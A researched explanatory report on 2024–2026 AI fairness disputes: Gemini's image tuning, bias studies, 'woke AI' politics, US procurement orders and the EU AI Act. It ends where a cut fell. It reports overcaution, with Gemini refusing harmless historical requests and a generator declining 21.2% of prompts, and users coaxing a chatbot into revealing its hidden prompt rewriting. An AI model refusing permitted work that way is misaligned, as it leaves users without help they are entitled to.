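# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2024: Gemini's images, "woke AI" and the disputes over AI law

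## Google's Gemini images and the problem they were meant to fix

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people differently without good reason, and of how to measure and correct such differences. A credit model that rejects women whose finances match those of the men it approves causes allocative harm, which means denying a group something of value. An image generator that draws every chief executive as a white man causes representational harm, which comes from how a system depicts a group or leaves it out.

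Much of the field's early evidence came from audits of commercial products. In a famous 2018 audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It was almost never wrong about lighter-skinned men but was wrong more than 30% of the time about some darker-skinned women. Vendors narrowed the gap considerably after the results were published, according to Balestrio's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

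Gebru went on to lead Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. Both belong to the AI ethics community, the researchers and advocates concerned mainly with harms AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. They co-wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots (Tech Brew, 2023), and both then left the company. They say Google forced them out. According to a TIME profile of Mitchell, Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had fired Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct.

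The AI safety community worries mainly that very capable AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. At the start of 2024 it differed from the AI ethics community chiefly over which dangers deserved attention first. Gemini's pictures were clearly an ethics concern.

### Why image generators needed correcting

An image generator learns from huge collections of captioned pictures, and whatever is common in them becomes its default. Many of these collections contain mostly white people and show most doctors as men, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, so a prompt for "a doctor" tends to produce a white man each time. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Federico Bianchi and colleagues found stereotypes in response to a broad range of ordinary prompts, including ones that mentioned only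 a trait, a job or an object. Neither asking for the opposite of the stereotype nor the companies' safeguards reliably removed it.

OpenAI had met the problem two years before Google did. It began previewing its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and critics soon complained that the prompt "CEO" usually produced white men and "angry man" produced Black men. That July, OpenAI announced a correction for prompts that describe a person without stating race or gender, such as "firefighter". The only result it published was that, after the change, users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This internal test measured whether people noticed variety but not whether the variety suited the request.

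OpenAI's correction is an early case of diversity tuning, meaning any adjustment that makes an image generator show a wider range of people than it would by default. The system added hidden terms such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Users worked out roughly how it operated, partly because words that nobody had typed began to appear in the pictures, as a 2022 press report in the AI Incident Database describes.

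### February to August 2024

Google introduced image generation in its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024 (*Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*). The feature used a model called Imagen 2. In *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, the company said it had done extensive adversarial testing and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output before release.

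Within three weeks, users on X were sharing pictures of a Black woman as an American founding father and of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. AP could not verify which prompts had produced them, but Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) printed one soldier image with its prompt, a plain request for an illustration of a German soldier from 1943. Other users could not get images of white people at all. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that one request for a glamour shot of a couple worked for "Chinese", "Jewish" and "South African" but failed for "white".

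On 21 February Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, acknowledged that Gemini was getting some historical images wrong, but said Google would continue to show a variety of people in response to open-ended prompts. The next morning the company stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave a fuller explanation on 23 February.

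Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff on 27 February. His memo, which Albergotti (2024) printed in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, also covered disputed text answers. He promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more thorough testing.

NPR understood him to be aiming for a relaunch within weeks, but it took six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the return to 28 August, when Google announced Imagen 3, a newer model. Images of people came back over the following days, only for paying subscribers and in English first. Google's *New in Gemini* ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

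### Two faults

One of the two causes Raghavan (2024) gave in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* was that Google's tuning to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show ..." This explains the images of the soldiers and the founding fathers.

The other cause, Raghavan wrote, was that the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and had begun to refuse harmless requests. In AP's tests that day, Gemini refused requests about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. Raghavan did not say which prompts he meant or why the model had become more cautious. His account also fits the glamour shots poorly, because a model that was cautious about ethnicity in general should have refused to show the Chinese couple as well as the white one. Google said it had never wanted Gemini to refuse pictures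 of any particular group, and there is no evidence that it wanted this, but it has not explained why Gemini treated the two couples differently.

The tuning fault is easier to reconstruct. It could arise from a simple instruction to pick an ethnicity at random from a list of five whenever a prompt mentions a person without specifying one. A hundred requests for "a person walking a dog" would then produce about twenty dog walkers from each group, all consistent with the request. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify an ethnicity either, so about eighty of a hundred soldiers would come from groups that were rare or absent in that army. The instruction checks only for an explicit label, even though the nationality and date already indicate the likely ethnicity.

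A rule that depends on context would start with what the prompt already establishes about the person. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built such a rule in *Beyond Overcorrection*. They had a language model complete a sentence about the person's gender and descent several times, then added the majority answer to the prompt. Such a rule leaves the dog walker's gender and descent open but specifies the soldier's. It would also leave "a Black teacher in a classroom" unchanged, which was Raghavan's own example of a prompt to obey literally.

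Friedrich and colleagues tested this on 60 prompts, 20 with no implied gender or race ("farmer") and 40 that implied one ("pope", "samurai"), generating 100 images for each. Most generators rarely showed people of the wrong gender or race, but they showed far too little variety where variety was possible. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety of these generators but made more errors like Gemini's. Rewriting prompts according to context produced more variety and fewer errors than Firefly or the other generators. The test was small, and its classification of prompts is open to argument, since it counts "president of the United States" as male.

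### What Google said and what outsiders inferred

Google said that it had tuned the feature but did not say how. The common account, that Gemini secretly rewrote users' prompts, comes from outside the company. Ars Technica wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before passing the prompt on, relying partly on an X user who claimed to have got the chatbot to describe how it worked. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reported that Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had posted a prompt about two weeks before the pause that appeared to expose the rewritten text, with ethnicities added. Chatbots can invent descriptions of themselves, so neither report proves that Gemini rewrote prompts, but together with OpenAI's precedent and the pictures, they make rewriting the most likely explanation.

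The evidence is better for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's next generator, because testers could read its expanded prompts. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, found that DALL-E 3 changed "a group of rich people" to "a diverse group". Slightly under half of the 20 resulting pictures showed some variety of skin tone. DALL-E 3 made no such addition to the prompt "rich people". All 20 pictures for "a successful person" showed a young white man.

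Medical researchers have found similar unevenness. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, 94.5% of the 400 hospital executives DALL-E depicted were white. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, 90% of the doctors DALL-E 3 depicted in adult critical care were not white, compared with 45.6% of real senior doctors in that specialty. The two studies may have used different versions and prompts, but a correction that depends on a prompt's wording would produce this pattern, because it could be too weak for one job title and too strong for another.

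### What it costs to ask for diversity

Researchers could test whether diversity tuning damages accuracy in general or Google had simply done it badly. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) assembled 756 cases, each naming a historical event and a group that took part in it. They used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders were present and which predominated. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93% correct. The team then asked DALL-E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion, an open model, to draw each group with and without an added request for diversity, and used software to classify the faces. They did not test Gemini because Google had paused it.

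The software sorted faces into seven racial groups, and the main score for race is the share of those groups that a picture correctly included or left out. DALL-E 3's results were as follows:

| Request to DALL-E 3 | Groups correctly included or left out | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diverse racial groups requested | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with historical facts added | 68.6% | 1.0 |

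(The last column converts the published percentages into numbers of groups.)

Asking for diversity lowered accuracy by about eight points. But DALL-E 3 already drew more than one group too many without such a request, so diversity requests cannot account for all the historical error. Classifier mistakes may also account for some of the surplus. The gender results are harder to trust because the paper prints four identical figures for two different generators under one of the requests.

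The encouraging result is in the last row, where a language model first looked up who had been present and added that to the prompt. The pictures were then more accurate than with no request for diversity at all. This probably overstates the method's accuracy a little, since the looked-up facts and the answer key both came from Wikipedia through the same kind of search. Telling the language model to think step by step helped less. It sometimes worked out that only men had taken part in an event but still planned how to add women.

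In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) started from Gemini's images of soldiers and blamed a habit, across the field, of treating any distinction between groups as unfair. They found that a model that ignored group differences entirely could do well on 32 of 37 existing fairness tests for language models.

Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of them, the right answer treats groups differently. For example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. In the other half, the right answer treats groups alike. The first score is the share of questions in the first half that a model gets right. The second is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, so it falls when the model distinguishes between groups that should be treated alike. A model that correctly distinguishes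 in 700 of 1,000 questions from the first half and wrongly does so in 300 of 1,000 from the other half scores 0.7 on both measures, since 700 ÷ 1,000 and 700 ÷ (700 + 300) both equal 0.7.

The test was run on ten language models. The two that scored highest on older fairness tests, at 0.95 or more, seldom scored above 0.75 on this one. More capable models were better at telling the two halves of the test apart but no better at recognising real differences. Instructions to be unbiased made models worse at recognising those differences in nearly every case. After being told to be fair, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

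These were text models, so the result applies to Gemini's images only by analogy. The analogy is close, because in both cases a blanket instruction to be fair overrode facts the system already had. Part of the test rests on contested values. Some questions assume that certain groups should get extra help in hiring, or that some people should not wear certain costumes, and a reader who rejects those premises will reject the scores that depend on them. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging the factual and value-laden parts together.

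### The generators of 2026

Google and OpenAI had both promised that their image generators would show a range of people, but Balestrio found little racial variety in two newer models. Balestrio asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person" and three equivalents, 400 times each, for 3,200 images in all. Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of the people in Google's images and 96.9% of those in OpenAI's as white. It classified no one in Google's 1,600 images as Black. It also classified 93.7% of the people in Google's images as women and 70.6% of those in OpenAI's as men. These labels are the software's guesses, and Balestrio used the companies' developer interfaces, which may not include any corrections made in the consumer apps.

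Tests using prompts about jobs gave similar results. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares generated pictures with US Census figures. On these prompts, Google's Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20%, and it underrepresented Black people on every prompt where their actual share was above 5%. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared the gender of people pictured by successive versions of Stable Diffusion, and 97% to 100% of the programmers were men. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was 80%, but the sample was only 20 pictures.

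Google's other fault, refusing ordinary requests, may also have persisted. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tested four image generators on 1,831 neutrally worded prompts and scored the results for stereotyping from 0 to 5. All four averaged above 3. Google's Nano Banana 2 had the lowest score, 3.16, but returned no image for 21.2% of prompts, mostly ones touching on race, religion or profession. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned images for nearly all prompts and scored worst, at 3.49. Google's lower score may be partly due to its missing images.

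### The argument over blame

Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, responded in TIME to critics of her field. She argued that ethics work begins by listing the ways people will foreseeably use a product, and that any such list should include historical pictures. She said Google had instead taken a "one size fits all" approach. She credited its developers with seeing that an uncorrected generator would overrepresent white people, but guessed that the staff best able to foresee other uses had too little power. Fortune (2024) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing. Albergotti, a technology journalist, thought it was a fixable technical error made by a company in a hurry.

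Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thought the aim was at fault. His most generous reading was that Google had abandoned its mission to organise the world's information because it was so afraid of criticism. A less generous one was that its staff had come to believe that treating people alike was not enough and that they had a duty to tell users what to think. He wanted those employees gone, along with the managers who had indulged them, up to and including Pichai. He quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who disputed the idea that Google had merely overlooked some cases. Silver argued that drawing Vikings or hockey players is the ordinary use of such a tool and that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed." A former Google AI researcher, speaking anonymously to The Free Press, similarly called the model "just a series of decisions that humans have made" (reprinted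 in Mind Matters, 2024).

Silver's point supports Mitchell as much as Thompson. If drawing Vikings is an ordinary use, Google could have foreseen it, which is her complaint. The critics are right that the variation was deliberate, since Raghavan said so. No public evidence shows that anyone at Google wanted the images of soldiers, and a rule that varies people without checking the context is enough to produce them. The main disagreement is whether a company should adjust who appears when the user has expressed no preference, as in a request for a picture of someone walking a dog.

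The 2026 measurements count against leaving generators alone, because an uncorrected default is not neutral, but they do not establish what mix a correction should aim for. OpenAI's stated target in 2022 was the world's population, while Krawczyk's was Google's users worldwide. The Census comparison uses the United States, and Baum and Villasenor point out that a street in Reykjavik and a street in Tokyo each need their own mix. Someone could want images of programmers to reflect the profession's actual makeup and still object to a mix that a company had chosen for its own reasons. Neither Raghavan in his post nor Pichai in his memo said what mix Google had been aiming for.

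## "Woke AI" as a political charge

Critics use "woke AI" for AI that they believe puts progressive opinions on race, gender or politics ahead of accuracy. "Woke" began as African American slang for alertness to racial injustice, and by the early 2020s American conservatives were using it mainly as an insult. Gemini's pictures of soldiers and founding fathers became the main example of "woke AI", but critics had already been making the charge against ChatGPT for over a year.

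The charge combines four claims: that chatbots' answers lean left, that their developers intended the lean, that work on fairness causes it, and that the government encouraged it. Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can detect a lean by asking a chatbot a thousand test questions, but proving that anyone intended it would take something like a subpoenaed email, and even that might not show that users ever saw the effects.

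### From ChatGPT to the party platform

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon posted pairs of similar requests that it handled differently. In a widely shared pair from early 2023, it declined to write a poem admiring Donald Trump but wrote one admiring Joe Biden. Another user asked whether someone could say a racial slur that nobody would hear if this was the only way to disarm a nuclear bomb. ChatGPT answered that saying the slur was never acceptable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the chatbot had shortcomings around bias. In February 2023 the company published guidelines in which it told the people who rated ChatGPT's answers not to favour any political group. It called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features." Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had become its critic, promised a rival that would be "maximum truth-seeking."

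Gemini's text answers drew the same complaint in February 2024. A user asked whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic champion who is a transgender woman, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered no, though Jenner said she would not mind. Asked whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, Gemini replied that it was impossible to say definitively. Both answers look like a general rule (do not demean people, do not take sides) applied to a question with an easy answer, much as the image tuning applied variety to a 1943 army. Chatbots vary their answers, so screenshots do not show how often Gemini would have given the same reply. But critics had a fair point that the Jenner answer put courtesy above the survival of humanity.

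Republicans in Congress asked whether the government was involved in this. In March 2024 Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, for documents about Gemini and the company's contacts with the Biden administration. He widened the inquiry a year later. According to Semafor's *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent*, a new subpoena demanded Alphabet's communications with or about the executive branch, as part of a broader investigation of online censorship. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* records that Jordan also wrote to 16 companies involved in AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, to find out whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" them.

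The charge also entered the 2024 election. In the platform it adopted on 15 July, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it called "dangerous" and blamed for holding back innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, the party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." Defense One (2024) reported that Trump had already promised the repeal at a rally in late 2023, before Gemini could generate images of people, so Gemini did not prompt it. Some opponents of the order objected more to how Biden had made it than to its politics. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, thought that a 110-page order issued without Congress had politicised the subject and derailed bipartisan work on a law.

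Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President J.D. Vance reminded his audience of pictures of a Black George Washington and of female American soldiers in the First World War. He said the administration would ensure that American AI systems were free from ideological bias.

### Do chatbots lean left?

The best-known early measurements of chatbots' political leanings came from David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand. In *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), he gave 24 chatbots 11 political questionnaires, ten times each. The questionnaires ask people to agree or disagree with statements about, say, taxes or abortion, and use the answers to place them on a scale. Nearly all the chatbots came out left of centre on most of the questionnaires.

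*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) objected to the method. Users rarely ask a chatbot to tick "agree" or "strongly disagree", and researchers usually have to force it to choose. The study used the 62 statements of one popular questionnaire and found that models' answers changed when they were not forced to choose, when the instruction was reworded and when the questions were open-ended. Paraphrasing a statement could also change the opinion a model gave. These results are a good reason to distrust the exact position that a questionnaire assigns to a model, but a weaker reason to dismiss the lean, because random instability should scatter models on both sides of the centre. A forced choice could still push them all the same way, and questionnaires alone cannot rule that out.

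Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in a study from Stanford and Dartmouth titled *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked readers to judge political slant. They had 24 models answer 30 political questions in ordinary prose and collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, a year after the controversy over Gemini's images. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant.

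The study did not score answers for accuracy, and many readers may see a correct answer about the causes of climate change as left-leaning, so a perceived slant does not show that an answer was wrong. But the result is hard to attribute to an artificial test format. It is also hard to attribute to partisan respondents, since supporters of both parties agreed on the direction of the slant.

AI laboratories have since published their own tests. In October 2025 OpenAI reported results on about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, worded with varying degrees of political slant. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Bias appeared mostly when prompts were emotionally charged, and strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity the most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of political bias, but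 that is a share of all answers, including the many unrelated to politics.

Anthropic's test, published a month later, used 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same help from opposing political sides, and scored whether a model's answers to both were similar in depth and quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Musk's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models to score the answers, so small differences call for caution, though it released the test for others to run. All these models now have successors. The test also measures something narrower than the Stanford study did, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still sound left-leaning when a user just asks a question.

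Together, the studies indicate that the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 did lean left, though unevenly, and that instructions can reduce the lean.

### Intent, fairness work and government pressure

Rozado also tested five base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots. These scored near the centre on average, though their answers were often incoherent. If the lean comes from the later training, it comes from a stage at which developers choose the examples and the raters. Rozado warned that this does not prove intent, since raters' habits or a company's general rules about politeness could have the same effect. OpenAI's published guidelines are also evidence against a deliberate lean, at least as official policy.

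Developers can steer a model on purpose, but in the clearest public case they steered it away from "woke" answers. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

Fairness work did cause Gemini's historical errors, in that Google deliberately added variety to its images and did so badly. Nobody has shown that it causes the left-wing lean in chatbots' text. Fulay and colleagues tested another possible explanation in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, only on true and false statements about everyday and scientific facts. The reward models then scored thousands of matched left- and right-wing statements. Overall,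 they gave the left-wing statements higher scores, and the gap was wider in larger models. It was large on climate, energy and labour unions, and small or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. The team found very little political content in the training data that could explain the gap. So at least some of the lean can arise without any instruction about diversity, though the reason is still unclear.

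Biden's order included equity and civil rights among its aims. By July 2024, Defense One reported, it had led to guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. Those measures address allocative harm. They do not govern what a company's chatbot says about a politician or whom an image generator draws. Jordan's demands were meant to find any less formal pressure. Officials had urged AI companies to work on harmful bias, which was among the voluntary commitments that leading developers made at the White House in July 2023, but no public document shows that an official asked for Gemini's images or for left-leaning answers.

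### Executive Order 14319

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its examples come from the Gemini episode, although it does not name Google: a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for others, and the answer about misgendering and nuclear war. The order attributes the historical pictures to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy.

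Federal agencies may now buy only large language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that it not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

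The second principle is narrower than the order's title suggests. It concerns intent, and a vendor can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing material such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any user's question. The order binds executive departments, the military, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations as buyers, but does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else. It also does not clearly cover its leading example, Gemini's pictures, because they came from an image model and the order defines a large language model as one that generates natural-language responses.

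Russell Vought, who directs the White House budget office, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. He dropped the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle. He told agencies to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026 and to ask every vendor for at least an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, materials for users, and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulation. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

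Vought exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. He also exempted AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies need only check whether models under free open-source licences fit the principles before using them, and they should draw on the guidance for image generators where feasible. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

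### Three departments, three standards

Agencies have written quite different contract terms from the same two principles. The strictest published terms are in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, the system's answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." A vendor could breach this term unintentionally. The vendor must test for bias, including with pairs of prompts that differ politically, and verify compliance again every year. If the department finds a material failure and the vendor does not fix it in time, the department may withhold payment, suspend the system's functions or end the contract. The terms do not apply to the contracts under which outside organisations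 run the department's national laboratories.

The contract that resulted from an order against "woke AI" requires some algorithmic fairness work, because the required tests must also check for demographic bias. The Department of Energy expects officials to assess an AI system's civil-rights implications before buying it.

By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, published a first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the 17 June version, which focused on data in large language models. That version drew more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, argued that the many vendors that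 resell or host other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality." Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies to chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The final text drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to the "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and must report within seven days any material change that makes output more biased or less truthful. The government may run automated tests for "unsolicited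 ideological content", among other things, and may suspend a model at any time. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, also noted a new cap of 25% of the affected order on what a vendor owes for removing a model after GSA ends a contract for cause.

The Pentagon followed on 20 October, when its purchasing chief, John Tenaglia, told the armed services that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. He also sent them model contract language, which they may adapt to the risk of each purchase. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the templates cover the documents a vendor must supply and the terms that go into the final contract.

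A company may therefore have to give the Department of Energy a neutral result, GSA a reasonable effort, and each of the armed services whatever that service writes into its contract, even if it sells them all the same chatbot.

### The government as a customer

Supporters of the order argue that a government agency that uses a chatbot to summarise evidence or answer the public needs accurate answers, and that taxpayers should not fund a tool that alters facts to suit an ideology. Few people would dispute this principle. Any large customer sets specifications. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told AP that this specification was light-touch because it asked companies to disclose an ideological agenda rather than forbidding them to have one. Companies can still sell any model they like to other customers.

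The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the policy a civil-liberties nightmare in August 2025. It argued that the government was using lucrative contracts to make companies fit their models to its views, and that discouraging work on bias would make models less accurate. The administration had given some grounds for this criticism. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House published a plan recommending that the federal standards agency remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risks. Under the order, incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism into AI counts as DEI, although researchers study both. A company that sells essentially the same model to everyone also has a reason to make a change for all its customers when one very large customer wants it.

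GSA's retreat met some of these objections. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the shorter clause reduced the room for political abuse but did not eliminate it. Will (2026) pointed out in *'Hallelujah'* that vendors must still supply documents tied to the principles on request. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they disliked.

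The principles of truth-seeking and neutrality can also conflict. If Fulay and colleagues are right, training a model to prefer true statements can move it to the left on some subjects. An official who wants truth-seeking would then accept an answer on climate that an official who wants neutrality might consider slanted, and the Department of Energy's terms leave that judgment to the government. Supporters can reply that somebody has to judge what the state buys, and that a vendor can challenge an unreasonable finding. That is also true of ordinary software contracts, but people seldom ask ordinary software about the party in power. Jordan's committee was investigating whether Biden's officials had pressured AI companies over what their products could generate, and Trump's order gives officials contractual leverage over the same thing.

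## The EU AI Act and the FAccT conference in Rio de Janeiro

While American politicians argued about chatbots' opinions, the European Union was finishing the AI Act, a law aimed mostly at allocative harm. Its main targets include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or assesses asylum claims. It would do little about images such as Gemini's 1943 soldiers. The Act binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and organisations that use them there.

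The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council, where national governments vote, approved it on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start two years later.

### Bans, high-risk systems and exceptions

The Act bans a short list of uses. Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, to infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data such as a face, or to read emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not run live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A court or independent authority must approve each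 use. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

Most of the rules on discrimination concern high-risk systems, which are AI systems used in eight listed sensitive areas, including education, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The developer of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor.

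Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. Software that converts CVs to a standard layout could qualify, but software that ranks applicants could not, because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The developer decides whether the exemption applies, but must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

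EU privacy law generally forbids processing data about ethnicity, but a lender can't check whether its model rejects Roma applicants unusually often without knowing which applicants are Roma. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use ethnicity data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, and if they restricted access to the data and deleted it afterwards.

Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start. They must describe who could be harmed, how, and what they would do about it. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, describes the duty in broadly these terms. An ordinary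 private employer that buys a hiring tool does not have to make this assessment.

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs it. Police and migration authorities must follow the high-risk rules, but they register their systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see. The Act classifies lie detectors for use at borders as high-risk rather than banning them.

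### What campaigners won

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, led a coalition that included Access Now and Amnesty International. In July 2023, 150 organisations asked negotiators to fully ban facial recognition in public places, ban predictive policing and the profiling of migrants, require assessments of effects on rights, and prevent developers from exempting themselves.

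The campaigners got part of what they wanted. The final law included a rights assessment, a right to complain to a regulator and a right to an explanation of some decisions, none of which were in the Commission's original 2021 draft. But that draft had treated every system in a listed area as high-risk, and the final law was weaker on this point.

Amnesty said lawmakers had put industry and police ahead of people's rights, and objected that European companies could still export systems that were illegal in the EU. Access Now called the law a failure for human rights. EDRi's coalition criticised the exceptions for security, policing and migration, which left people least protected where the state has most power over them. It also wanted the people affected to have a say in the rights assessments, but the Act does not require this.

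Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for Parliament with Dragoş Tudorache, answered that Parliament had secured bans on unacceptable uses and protection for workers and citizens. Parliament had voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, but national governments had refused. Supporters of the exceptions could also point to the search for an abducted child, which a ban would clearly hinder. The campaigners' case was stronger on national security, where the Act requires no authorisation, registration or assessment.

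### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The timetable is now as follows:

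| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 |
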